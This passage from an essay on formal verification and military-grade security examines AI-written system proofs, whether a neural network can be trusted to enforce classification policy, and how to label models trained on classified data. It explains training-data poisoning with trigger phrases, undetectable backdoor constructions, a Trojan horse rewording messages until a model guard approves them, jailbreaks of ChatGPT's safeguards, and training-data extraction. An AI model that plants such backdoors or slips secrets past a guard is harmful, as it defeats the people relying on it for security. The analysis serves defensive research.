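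The evidence varies along the chain. The proof assistant Lean checked the compiler, the task manager and some of the circuits. The agents checked the steps from those circuits to the netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, with tools that test whether two circuit descriptions are logically equivalent. Such a tool can show that a translation preserved a circuit, but not that the original circuit was right. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. The chain is therefore not a continuous proof, despite the title's "from application to silicon", and these checks end at the netlist, before the physical layout.

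Hickey read none of the proofs. Agents reviewed each other's designs and logged their errors, and the log's numbering reached 256 during the mathematical work. The entries include claims that went beyond the evidence and flaws in the wording of theorems. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but this follows from the use of Lean and is little evidence of the agents' judgement.

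| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) | Hickey's system (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, as compiled | Compiler, task manager and part of a chip |
| Proof text | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | About 22,000 lines, including the programs |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two people | 7 days, within a five-week project |
| AI cost | None | Under $3,000 | Consumer subscriptions; no total published |
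| Human part | Writing the proofs | Design and 6,058 prompts | Design decisions and daily rulings |

Hickey also did a substantial share of the work, working about 37 hours during the project's last five days.

### Which objections cheap proof removes

The seL4 team's 11 person-years on the kernel itself come to about 3 lines of C per working day, within the range of 2 to 6 that specialists had estimated in 1987. Tools had improved greatly, but the team proved much more about each line. If both xv6 researchers worked on all 102 days, they verified about 33 lines per person per day, including the time to invent their method. The comparable figure for seL4, which includes work on tools, is about 1.5. A1 verification stopped at the design mainly because of labour cost, which is no longer a good reason for kernels of this size.

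Faster proofs also address much of Peter Neumann's complaint that vendors would be several versions ahead by the time anyone finished a proof. The xv6 researchers moved their proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours. A vendor could re-prove each release before shipping it, although a government evaluator might still take months to accept the result.

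The shortage of specialists has eased less. All three people behind the 2026 projects were experts, and the xv6 agents needed expert help whenever they had to decide what to prove. There is no evidence yet that an ordinary product team could do the same. Both systems are also tiny compared with a commercial operating system. Proof also does not fix the missing features and weak demand that ended DEC's kernel project.

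Proof checking also changes who needs a clearance. A proof checker applies the same test to every proof, so customers need not trust the author, whether a loyal employee, a spy or an AI. They must still trust the checker and whoever wrote the specification, the hardware model and the list of assumptions. An attacker who can weaken the checker or any of those documents no longer needs to hide anything in the code.

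### Whether the specification says what people need

In 2009, Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a proved implementation still has the same bugs as its specification. They argued that people can examine the specification more easily because it is shorter and simpler than the code. This advantage is smaller for xv6, where the theorem about console output depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' definitions and about 21,000 more lines that describe the processor. The Anderson panel's demand for complete analysis therefore applies to the statement the code was checked against rather than to the code, and for xv6 that statement is several times longer than the kernel.

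A proof checker can accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that each restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The proof was valid, and Rocq had accepted it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that far.

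McLean's System Z had exposed the same weakness in a definition of security, and LOCK's proof had that weakness too once the system became a mail guard. Such mistakes are easier to repair when proofs take less work, since people can correct the statement and have agents prove it again. They may also become more common, because agents can produce theorems faster than anyone can read them.

Hickey tries to control this by having agents question the person about the written goals before the work starts. The agents look for gaps and contradictions, and the answers become the requirements. Afterwards, the agents also restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version, so a reader of the restatement can never be misled into believing more than the agents proved. But a true, readable restatement can still omit the property that matters, such as a limit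 on what an uncleared user can learn from timing, and only someone who knows what the system is for will notice.

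## Whether a neural network could be part of the trusted computing base, 2016–2026

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 start from specifications that people wrote and concern code that people can read. A neural network is a program that mostly multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. A training process adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses any of them individually.

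A neural network doesn't have to meet the Class A1 criteria if its job requires no trust. If a clerk uses a language model to tidy up a draft, the kernel can confine the model like a text editor or any other untrusted program. But suppose a mail guard, like the one that grew out of LOCK, uses a language model instead of human reviewers to decide whether each message from the Secret network can be released. Enforcement of the security policy then depends on the model, so the model is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) as the Orange Book defines it, and must meet the Class A1 criteria.

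### The policy and the specification

The guard's policy is easy to state in English as "only unclassified messages may leave," but a formal model needs a mathematical condition, and "unclassified" here describes what a text reveals to someone who reads it. The Bell–LaPadula model avoids this difficulty by taking every object's label as given and only comparing labels, but the reviewing network has to supply the label. The first A1 criterion, a formal model sufficient to support the policy, is therefore not met. A hand-written program that judged the meaning of messages would fail in the same way, because the task itself causes the failure.

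A network with a narrower job can come closer to having a formal top-level specification (FTLS), which must describe everything an operation does. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories. Researchers have written ten mathematical properties that relate ranges of the inputs to the scores, but these do not describe the networks' behaviour fully enough to be an FTLS. The weights describe each network's behaviour exactly, but using them as the specification would repeat the mistake of the mathematicians who derived an FTLS from finished code, because the network would match its specification whatever it did.

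*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first issued in 2016) proposed a way to verify a system without specifying its machine-learning component. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubted that anyone could write that property for a component that distinguishes people from other objects. They argued that designers may not need to, and should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from every object, a rule that does not mention the machine-learning component. The car should also check, as it drives, that the conditions assumed in the proof still hold.

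This helps with the car because distance has a mathematical definition. For the guard, the corresponding property is that no Secret information leaves, which again depends on the undefined term. The designer could instead release only messages that, according to their labels, derive entirely from unclassified files. That rule is easy to formalise, but the label check would then enforce the policy, and the network would no longer need to be trusted.

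### World models and their critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, applied similar thinking to AI systems that act in the world at large. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that anyone can check, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

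The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. The case for this work resembles the Anderson panel's case against relying on attack teams, because testers can miss a serious failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

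In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than any software could realistically obtain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic similarly says that one proposal involving biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

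*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further, arguing that even if someone built a safe AI system, nobody could prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is a reason to doubt very broad guarantees, but the argument relies heavily on intuitions about complex systems and does not rule out narrower guarantees. Researchers have since proved some of these narrower guarantees for networks with millions of weights.

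The proposal already partly answers Dickson. Dalrymple and colleagues allow several competing world models and accept bounds on probability instead of certainty, so the rules need not be complete. But if all the models leave out the same effect, the calculated bound will be wrong. A better reply is to begin with requirements that do not involve biology. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests starting with computer security, where it is fairly easy to specify that nobody gains access without valid credentials.

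That reply is strong for classified data. Access rules concern labels, programs and memory, so the only world model needed is a model of the hardware. Dickson's objection still partly applies, as the errors in the xv6 project's hardware model showed. But people can find and correct such errors, while they have no comparable way to correct a model of everything a reader might infer from a message.

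The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. In 2024 the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind one. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency then cancelled the next phase of the programme's machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

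In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents produce verified software, hardware and other designs, and had chosen cybersecurity as its first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. The programme still funds work on proofs about neural controllers, but a firewall would add ordinary code to the TCB, and the AI that wrote the code could stay outside it.

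### What verifiers can prove about a network

Tools that prove properties of networks have nevertheless improved a great deal. They most often prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Let fₖ(x) be the network's score for class k on input x, and let c be the correct class. The network is robust at x within a distance ε if

f_c(x′) > fₖ(x′) for every other class k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

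There are far too many possible values of x′ to test one by one, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs instead. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

For example, the property to prove might be y ≤ 1.5, which is true because y is the distance between the two inputs and cannot exceed 1. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is too loose a bound to prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

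Each unit like h₁ can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best tools avoid most of the splitting by tracking linear relationships between units, which gives tighter limits than tracking each unit's range separately. They also process many cases at once on graphics processors.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

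| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advisories | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence get the same class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to small changes in an image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
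| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness to small changes in an image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixel values | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The VGG-16 results show that size alone does not rule out a proof, but each of those proofs covers only changes to one particular image. A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. Language models are transformers, and the two transformers in the competition were much harder to verify than VGG-16, although they were about 2,000 times smaller. They had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

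A network can be trained to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 57 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the answer for only 35 percent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

The sentence filters come closest to the guard's job. One of them is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each problem, researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, used a larger language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and defined a box of values containing all the lists. The verifier then checked whether the filter gave the right class everywhere in the box. The filter failed to do so in 662 of the 1,080 problems. Where the verifier proved the filter correct, the proof did not cover the language model that produced the numbers,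 and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

The verifiers are not yet as trustworthy as a proof assistant. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or unusable counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Most came from one new tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Wrong proofs are harder to catch, because the competition penalises one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. The people who set those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

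Many tools' proofs also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results, so the network that runs can differ slightly from the one in the proof. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, which would bring network verification closer to the standard of seL4. Better tools may come quickly, since Vibecheck, which finished a close second with no wrong answers, took two months to build with an AI coding agent.

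### From the specification to the weights

An A1 developer had to map the FTLS to the code. Nobody can map a specification to a neural network by reading its weights, because no single weight stands for a label check or an error message. Interpretability researchers try to recover such a map by working out what the internal parts of a trained network compute.

They have succeeded completely only in small cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program to do the same job. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. The proof covers only the Python program. Extending it to the network would also require a proof that the two agree on every input.

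Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this extra step by discarding the network. They expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models appear "far too messy" for easy verification. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and writes them as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware will not run any code without such a proof. An AI system that nobody understands could still propose actions if it supplied a proof that each one was safe.

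The xv6 project has since shown that AI agents can write proofs about a whole small operating system, so part of this plan now looks realistic. But under the plan, the network should still stay outside the TCB. The plan offers little help with jobs that people only know how to do with a network, such as judging what a message reveals, unless someone can extract a compact algorithm for them. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

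Other researchers keep the network and try to strengthen interpretability findings about it. Such a finding often describes how a network handled one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend these findings to all inputs close to the original. One experiment tested whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word or word fragment after any small change to the numbers representing the text.

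The method includes a safety factor to allow for error in its calculations. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of the samples at a distance of 0.002, but some of its certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated the wrong certificates across all 450 test cases, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the certified share to 40 percent. Because the evidence for that factor comes from tests, these certificates are weaker than proofs. They also certify only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

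Interpretability can still help an evaluator, for example by suggesting which parts of a network to test or by exposing a hidden behaviour, but it cannot yet account for all the weights of a large model. The correspondence requirement was meant to show that the code does nothing beyond its specification. The unexplained weights matter most for that purpose because they could contain a trap door.

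### Small, tamper-proof and always invoked

A neural network only partly meets the Anderson panel's three requirements for a reference monitor. The guard's kernel can make sure every outgoing message passes through the network, which meets the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. The kernel can also prevent other programs from changing the weights. The code that runs the network is repetitive and fairly short, so someone could probably prove it correct.

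Even with the weights protected, the check is not tamper-proof, because the sender chooses the network's input. A Trojan horse on the Secret network could try many wordings until it found one that the model wrongly approved. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An ordinary label check is not vulnerable to this attack because it compares two labels and ignores the wording.

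The network also fails the third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. The network's weights count towards its size because they determine what it does. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

Verifying a neural network can also be mathematically hard. One set of problems in the competition turns logical formulas into networks. Each input represents a variable, half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The outputs can satisfy both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 only if some choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is NP-complete, and a verifier that could settle every such network quickly could also decide this quickly. Particular networks may still be easy, and α,β-CROWN settled all 100 in the set. A designer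 who wanted a network in the TCB would have to choose one whose properties were easy to prove, much as the designers of A1 systems chose small kernels.

### Training as a route for subversion

Some of A1's development controls apply easily to neural networks. A developer can keep the weights under configuration management and digitally sign the file so that customers can confirm they have an exact copy. But training produces the weights much as a compiler produces object code, and an attacker can use either process to plant a trap door. An attacker who targets training may not need access to the developer's premises, because language models learn largely from text that strangers have published.

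In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text such an attacker would need. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest and the poisoned share of its data was far smaller.

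The experiment produced gibberish, which is a nuisance but not a leak, so it does not show that 250 documents could teach the guard's model to approve Secret messages. It does show that adding more clean text is a poor defence. Clearing the staff, as Jelen proposed for Class A2, would not help either if the attack came from whoever wrote the training text.

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, given standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the altered network checks whether its input contains a hidden digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an input to get the answer they want, but finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the key is as hard as forging a signature.

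An inspector who could read that network might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction prevents this for certain simple networks that start from randomly chosen features. The trainer picks the random numbers dishonestly, and no efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

Suppose an honest network of this kind is robust, while its backdoored twin is not. A fast verifier that never gives a wrong proof cannot certify the twin, so it must nearly always fail to certify the honest network too. Otherwise it would provide a way to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not cover every kind of network, but it shows that inspecting the finished weights cannot be a general substitute for controlling how they were made.

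A developer could control the training by approving every document, recording every step and taking random numbers from a source the trainer cannot influence. The last measure would block the second construction. If the developer first eliminated the small rounding differences between machines, an independent team could repeat the training and compare the weights to confirm that they came from the recorded data and procedure. Someone would still have to make sure that the data contained nothing malicious, which is feasible for a small network like those in ACAS Xu. But a large language model may learn from hundreds of billions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to read 200 billion.

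## Classified data inside a trained model: labels, training and current rules, 2023–2026

If some of a model's training documents are classified, its weights contain information derived from them. Controlling the training data does not determine who may use the model. In the Orange Book's terms, the file of weights is an object, so it needs a sensitivity label.

### The label of a trained model

The strict rule gives the model the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its training data. For inputs labelled (L₁, C₁) to (Lₙ, Cₙ), that label is

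(highest of L₁, …, Lₙ; C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

Suppose a developer trains a model on three sets of documents:

| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| Reactor reports | (Secret, Nuclear) |
| Cipher manuals | (Confidential, Crypto) |
| Orbit records | (Secret, Satellite) |
| Trained model | (Secret, {Nuclear, Crypto, Satellite}) |

An analyst with a Secret clearance and the Nuclear and Crypto categories may read two of the three sets but may not use the model. The three categories allow eight combinations. Four of them allow a person with a Secret clearance to read the reactor reports, but only the combination of all three allows that person to use the model. With ten categories, only one combination in 1,024 would allow use of the model.

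Everything the model writes carries the same label, even an answer about the weather, until someone with authority lowers it. The label can also be too low, because facts that are harmless separately may be sensitive together.

ADEPT-50 raised file labels by the same rule, which it called the "high-water mark", and users ended up with files they could not reopen. Access lists shrank in a similar way. Schaefer explains that a new file's list was the intersection of the lists of all the files opened in the session. If one file was open to Adams, Baker and Clark, a second to Adams, Baker and Diaz, and a third to Adams, Clark and Diaz, a summary of all three was open only to Adams.

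An ADEPT-50 user could return to a low label by logging out and starting a new session. But a model's label covers its whole training history, because each round of training starts from the weights the last one produced. The only sure way to lower the label is to go back to an older copy of the model.

### Why training loses the labels

During training, a program takes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better. The next batch changes many of the same weights. After training, no part of the model file belongs to a particular document, so there is nowhere to attach that document's label. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate privileged knowledge from general abilities without damaging the model.

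*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which attackers made language models repeat training text word for word, including personal information. The attacks worked even on text that had appeared in a single document, and larger models leaked more. They also worked on fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller, specialised set of data. A developer therefore cannot assume that mixing a few secret documents with millions of public ones will keep the secret ones from being extracted.

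Under the noninterference test, a model is safe for users without the Crypto category if deleting every Crypto document before training would not change the answers it gives them. A single model trained on everything will normally fail, because the developer included those documents to change its answers.

Differential privacy relaxes this test. It adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible models,

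Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

If ε and δ are 0, the record has no effect, as noninterference requires, but the model also learns nothing from it. Larger values let the model learn patterns that many records share. Alabdulkareem and colleagues object that in a store of classified documents, these patterns are secret too. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. With δ = 0, the limit for 1,000 records is e^(1000ε).

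An easier approach is to tell the model what each user may see and rely on it to refuse other requests. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues tested access control by prompt and found it ineffective. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer models may follow such rules better, but the model would still be part of the trusted computing base (TCB) and would present all the difficulties of the mail guard.

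### An adapter for each set of documents

Training a separate model for each label avoids the problem, but each model then learns from less data. *DOMBA* (2024) found that this could make the models much less useful. Its alternative divides the documents between two models and combines their predictions so that a word is likely only if both models assign it a fairly high probability. A secret that appears in only one model's training data is then unlikely to be output, though leaks are still possible. The method depends on keeping all documents that share a secret in the same model's training data.

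Most later proposals use adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the adapter adds only 65,536.

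SecureLLM, developed at MIT with an author from the US Space Force, trains one adapter for each "silo" of data and connects each user only to the adapters they are permitted to use. Alabdulkareem and colleagues call the result provably secure. Deleting every document in the Crypto silo, for example, would change only the Crypto adapter, so users without that adapter would get the same answers as before. This meets the noninterference test, provided that nothing learned from Crypto documents has influenced the other adapters, for instance through the choice of training settings.

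A kernel that enforces labels could guarantee much of this even if the training program is untrusted. A program working at (Secret, Nuclear) cannot read the cipher manuals, and the \*-property keeps it from writing weights to any file with a lower label, so the adapter becomes an ordinary labelled file. The kernel still has to clear the memory of the processors used for training, and covert channels could still leak data.

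Making several adapters work together is harder. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested this with three databases and Llama-2-7B, a small language model. The model had to turn English questions into database queries, some of which needed data from two or three databases. No adapter had been trained on such combinations. The best method ran the model once with each permitted adapter and, for each possible next word, kept the highest score from any run.

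The table shows the number of edits needed to turn the model's query into the correct one, divided by the number of parts in the correct query. A score of zero means the two queries match. The figures are averages over questions about one, two and three databases.

| Method | Computer-generated questions | Questions reworded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on every database and combination (insecure) | 0.00 | 0.15 |
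| One model trained on every database but no combinations (insecure) | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| PEM Addition, an earlier way to combine adapters | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SecureLLM's best method | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Separate adapters therefore did about as well as a single insecure model that had not been trained on combinations. This is a low standard, because the insecure model got at most 3.3 percent of the questions about several databases exactly right. SecureLLM does not report this percentage for its own method, but the edit distances of 0.2 to 0.4 on these questions suggest that most of the queries were wrong. Alabdulkareem and colleagues expected practical systems to need a much stronger model.

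### What happens as categories multiply

A developer can avoid combining adapters by training one for each combination of categories that some user holds, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each new category.

| Categories | One adapter per category | One adapter per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

Four classification levels could make the numbers in the last column about four times larger. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that real organisations use only some of the combinations. Each combination in use still needs its own training run.

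Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods on two models with seven to eight billion weights. "Activate" switches on all the user's adapters and averages their effects. "Merge" combines the adapters into one beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter on all the data that the user may see. They then asked questions about a subject with the right adapter switched on, asked them again with an adapter for other subjects, and measured the drop in accuracy. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when users had access to two subjects:

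| Test | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Union did best on all three. Activate broke down when users had more than two subjects, and Merge got steadily worse as the number of subjects grew. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not scale beyond a handful of subjects or support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. Military labels have both hierarchical levels and overlapping categories.

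The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret as a measure of security, because a small drop may mean either that the wrong adapter contains too much information about the subject or that the right one has learned too little. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer a second measure, which tests how well an auditor can tell from the model's responses which subject's adapter is active. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With one subject active, the average scores on four of the five datasets were between 0.93 and 1.00.

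Even a perfect score shows only that the adapters differ. If the Nuclear training set had mistakenly included ten cipher manuals, the Nuclear and Crypto adapters would still be easy to tell apart. The proof that each response uses only permitted adapters is stronger evidence, but it assumes that someone sorted the documents correctly. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study that combines adapters by role, reports an average of only 0.65 on this measure for three SimpleQA subjects, which means the adapters were hard to tell apart. They were still useful, raising accuracy on art questions from 0.5 to 16 percent.

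*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) reduces the number of adapters in use at once. The system compares a question with the documents used to train each adapter the user may access, picks the closest matches and weights their answers by similarity. It matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters on two datasets. A strict label on the answer has to cover all the adapters the user may access, including those the system rejected, because the choice depended on comparing them all.

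*Permit* (2026) argues that separate modules require too many resources as the number of roles, levels and subjects grows. It instead adjusts the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions as the model answers. This scales better, but the weights that serve every user still contain every secret. Security therefore depends on the adjustment working for every possible question, which nobody can prove for a large model.

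### Checking clearances before retrieval

The documents can also stay out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. If the search covers only documents that the user may read, the model cannot reveal any others. The documents keep their labels, and an ordinary access check takes the place of adapters. The answer's label is the lowest one that dominates the labels of the model, the question and the retrieved documents.

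A program has to check which documents a user may read before it searches them. If it ranks all documents and then hides the forbidden ones, the ranking can still leak information, because search engines commonly score a word by how rare it is in the whole collection, including the forbidden documents. Büttcher and Clarke, cited by Jayaraman and colleagues, showed in 2005 that users of a shared file search could use such rankings to learn about the contents of files they were not allowed to read.

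Conversations with several people need a stricter check. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone involved must be authorised to see whatever the model uses. The model is therefore limited to the intersection of their permissions, as on ADEPT-50. This restriction is less burdensome here because it ends with the conversation.

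Alabdulkareem and colleagues thought retrieval was not enough, because a model cannot look up what it does not understand. They gave the example of a database whose structure is secret. This was a serious objection for Llama-2, which could read only about 4,000 words and word fragments at a time. Current models can read far more, so a system can retrieve both the database's structure and its data for a cleared user. Fine-tuning may still work better where the knowledge is spread over too many documents to retrieve at once.

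Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers, because labelled documents in a retrieval system need no retraining. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so changing models means training every adapter again. This is a practical concern for the Pentagon, where about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models by September 2026, after a contract dispute, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

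### Attribution and unlearning

If a developer has already trained one model on mixed data, two techniques can partly replace labels. Data attribution estimates which training documents affected an answer. Doing this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn and comparing the results, which takes far too much computation. Influence functions approximate the comparison by estimating how each document would change the weights. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that typical answers drew on many training passages instead of a few.

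This makes attribution a poor source of labels. An answer's label must cover every document that affected it, and nearly every document has some effect. If the developer ignores effects below a threshold, the label becomes an estimate, and the answer could reveal a secret from a document whose effect fell just below the threshold. Attribution is more useful after a leak, when investigators want to know where the text came from.

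Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. A developer might use it to remove the Crypto material and then lower the model's label, but the evidence so far does not justify such a declassification. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with methods designed to preserve their usefulness still had, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge through small changes to the weights, which rounding undid.

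Adapters let a developer remove exactly the learning that came from particular data. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which keeps a separate adapter for each access level. Deleting an adapter removes everything learned from its data, as long as that data was not used elsewhere in training. If the developer has trained an adapter for every combination of ten categories, removing one category means deleting the 512 adapters, out of 1,023, whose combinations include it.

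### What the official rules require

The US government now faces these questions in practice. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. The market is also larger than the one A1's vendors had. The founder of one AI platform used across the Defense Department told Fortune (2026) that the market for infrastructure for secure government use of AI was probably worth $2 billion.

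Until recently, models on these networks could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. The Decoder, summarising a 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and the first trials would use unclassified data. These precautions are sensible, but they concern who handles the data during training and leave open what label the model should carry afterwards.

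The department's general rules do not settle this either. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), issued in July 2025, covers AI systems that the department or its contractors operate. Each part of the department may adapt its guidance. The guide does not discuss differences between classification levels, except that it points to existing policies for systems that handle the most restricted intelligence.

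The guide recognises parts of the problem. It lists attacks that infer whether a record was in the training data and warns about the risks of aggregating information. It calls for records of where training data came from, partly to help categorise the resulting system, and recommends reviewing that category at least whenever the system needs a new authorisation. But DoD asks for discussions between security staff, data scientists, classification authorities and data owners, rather than setting rules for comparing labels, as the Orange Book did.

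The guide's development instructions call for several kinds of evidence about a model: code reviews, integrity checks, vulnerability scans, performance tests and a list of software components. The results go into a package for the official who authorises the system. If serious flaws remain, that official can refuse permission or give written reasons for going ahead. None of this is formal evidence, but the guide draws its security controls from a catalogue that includes the surviving A1 requirements, such as a formal policy model, so an official could add them. A requirement for formal proof could reasonably apply to the code that selects adapters or filters documents, but not to the model's judgement.

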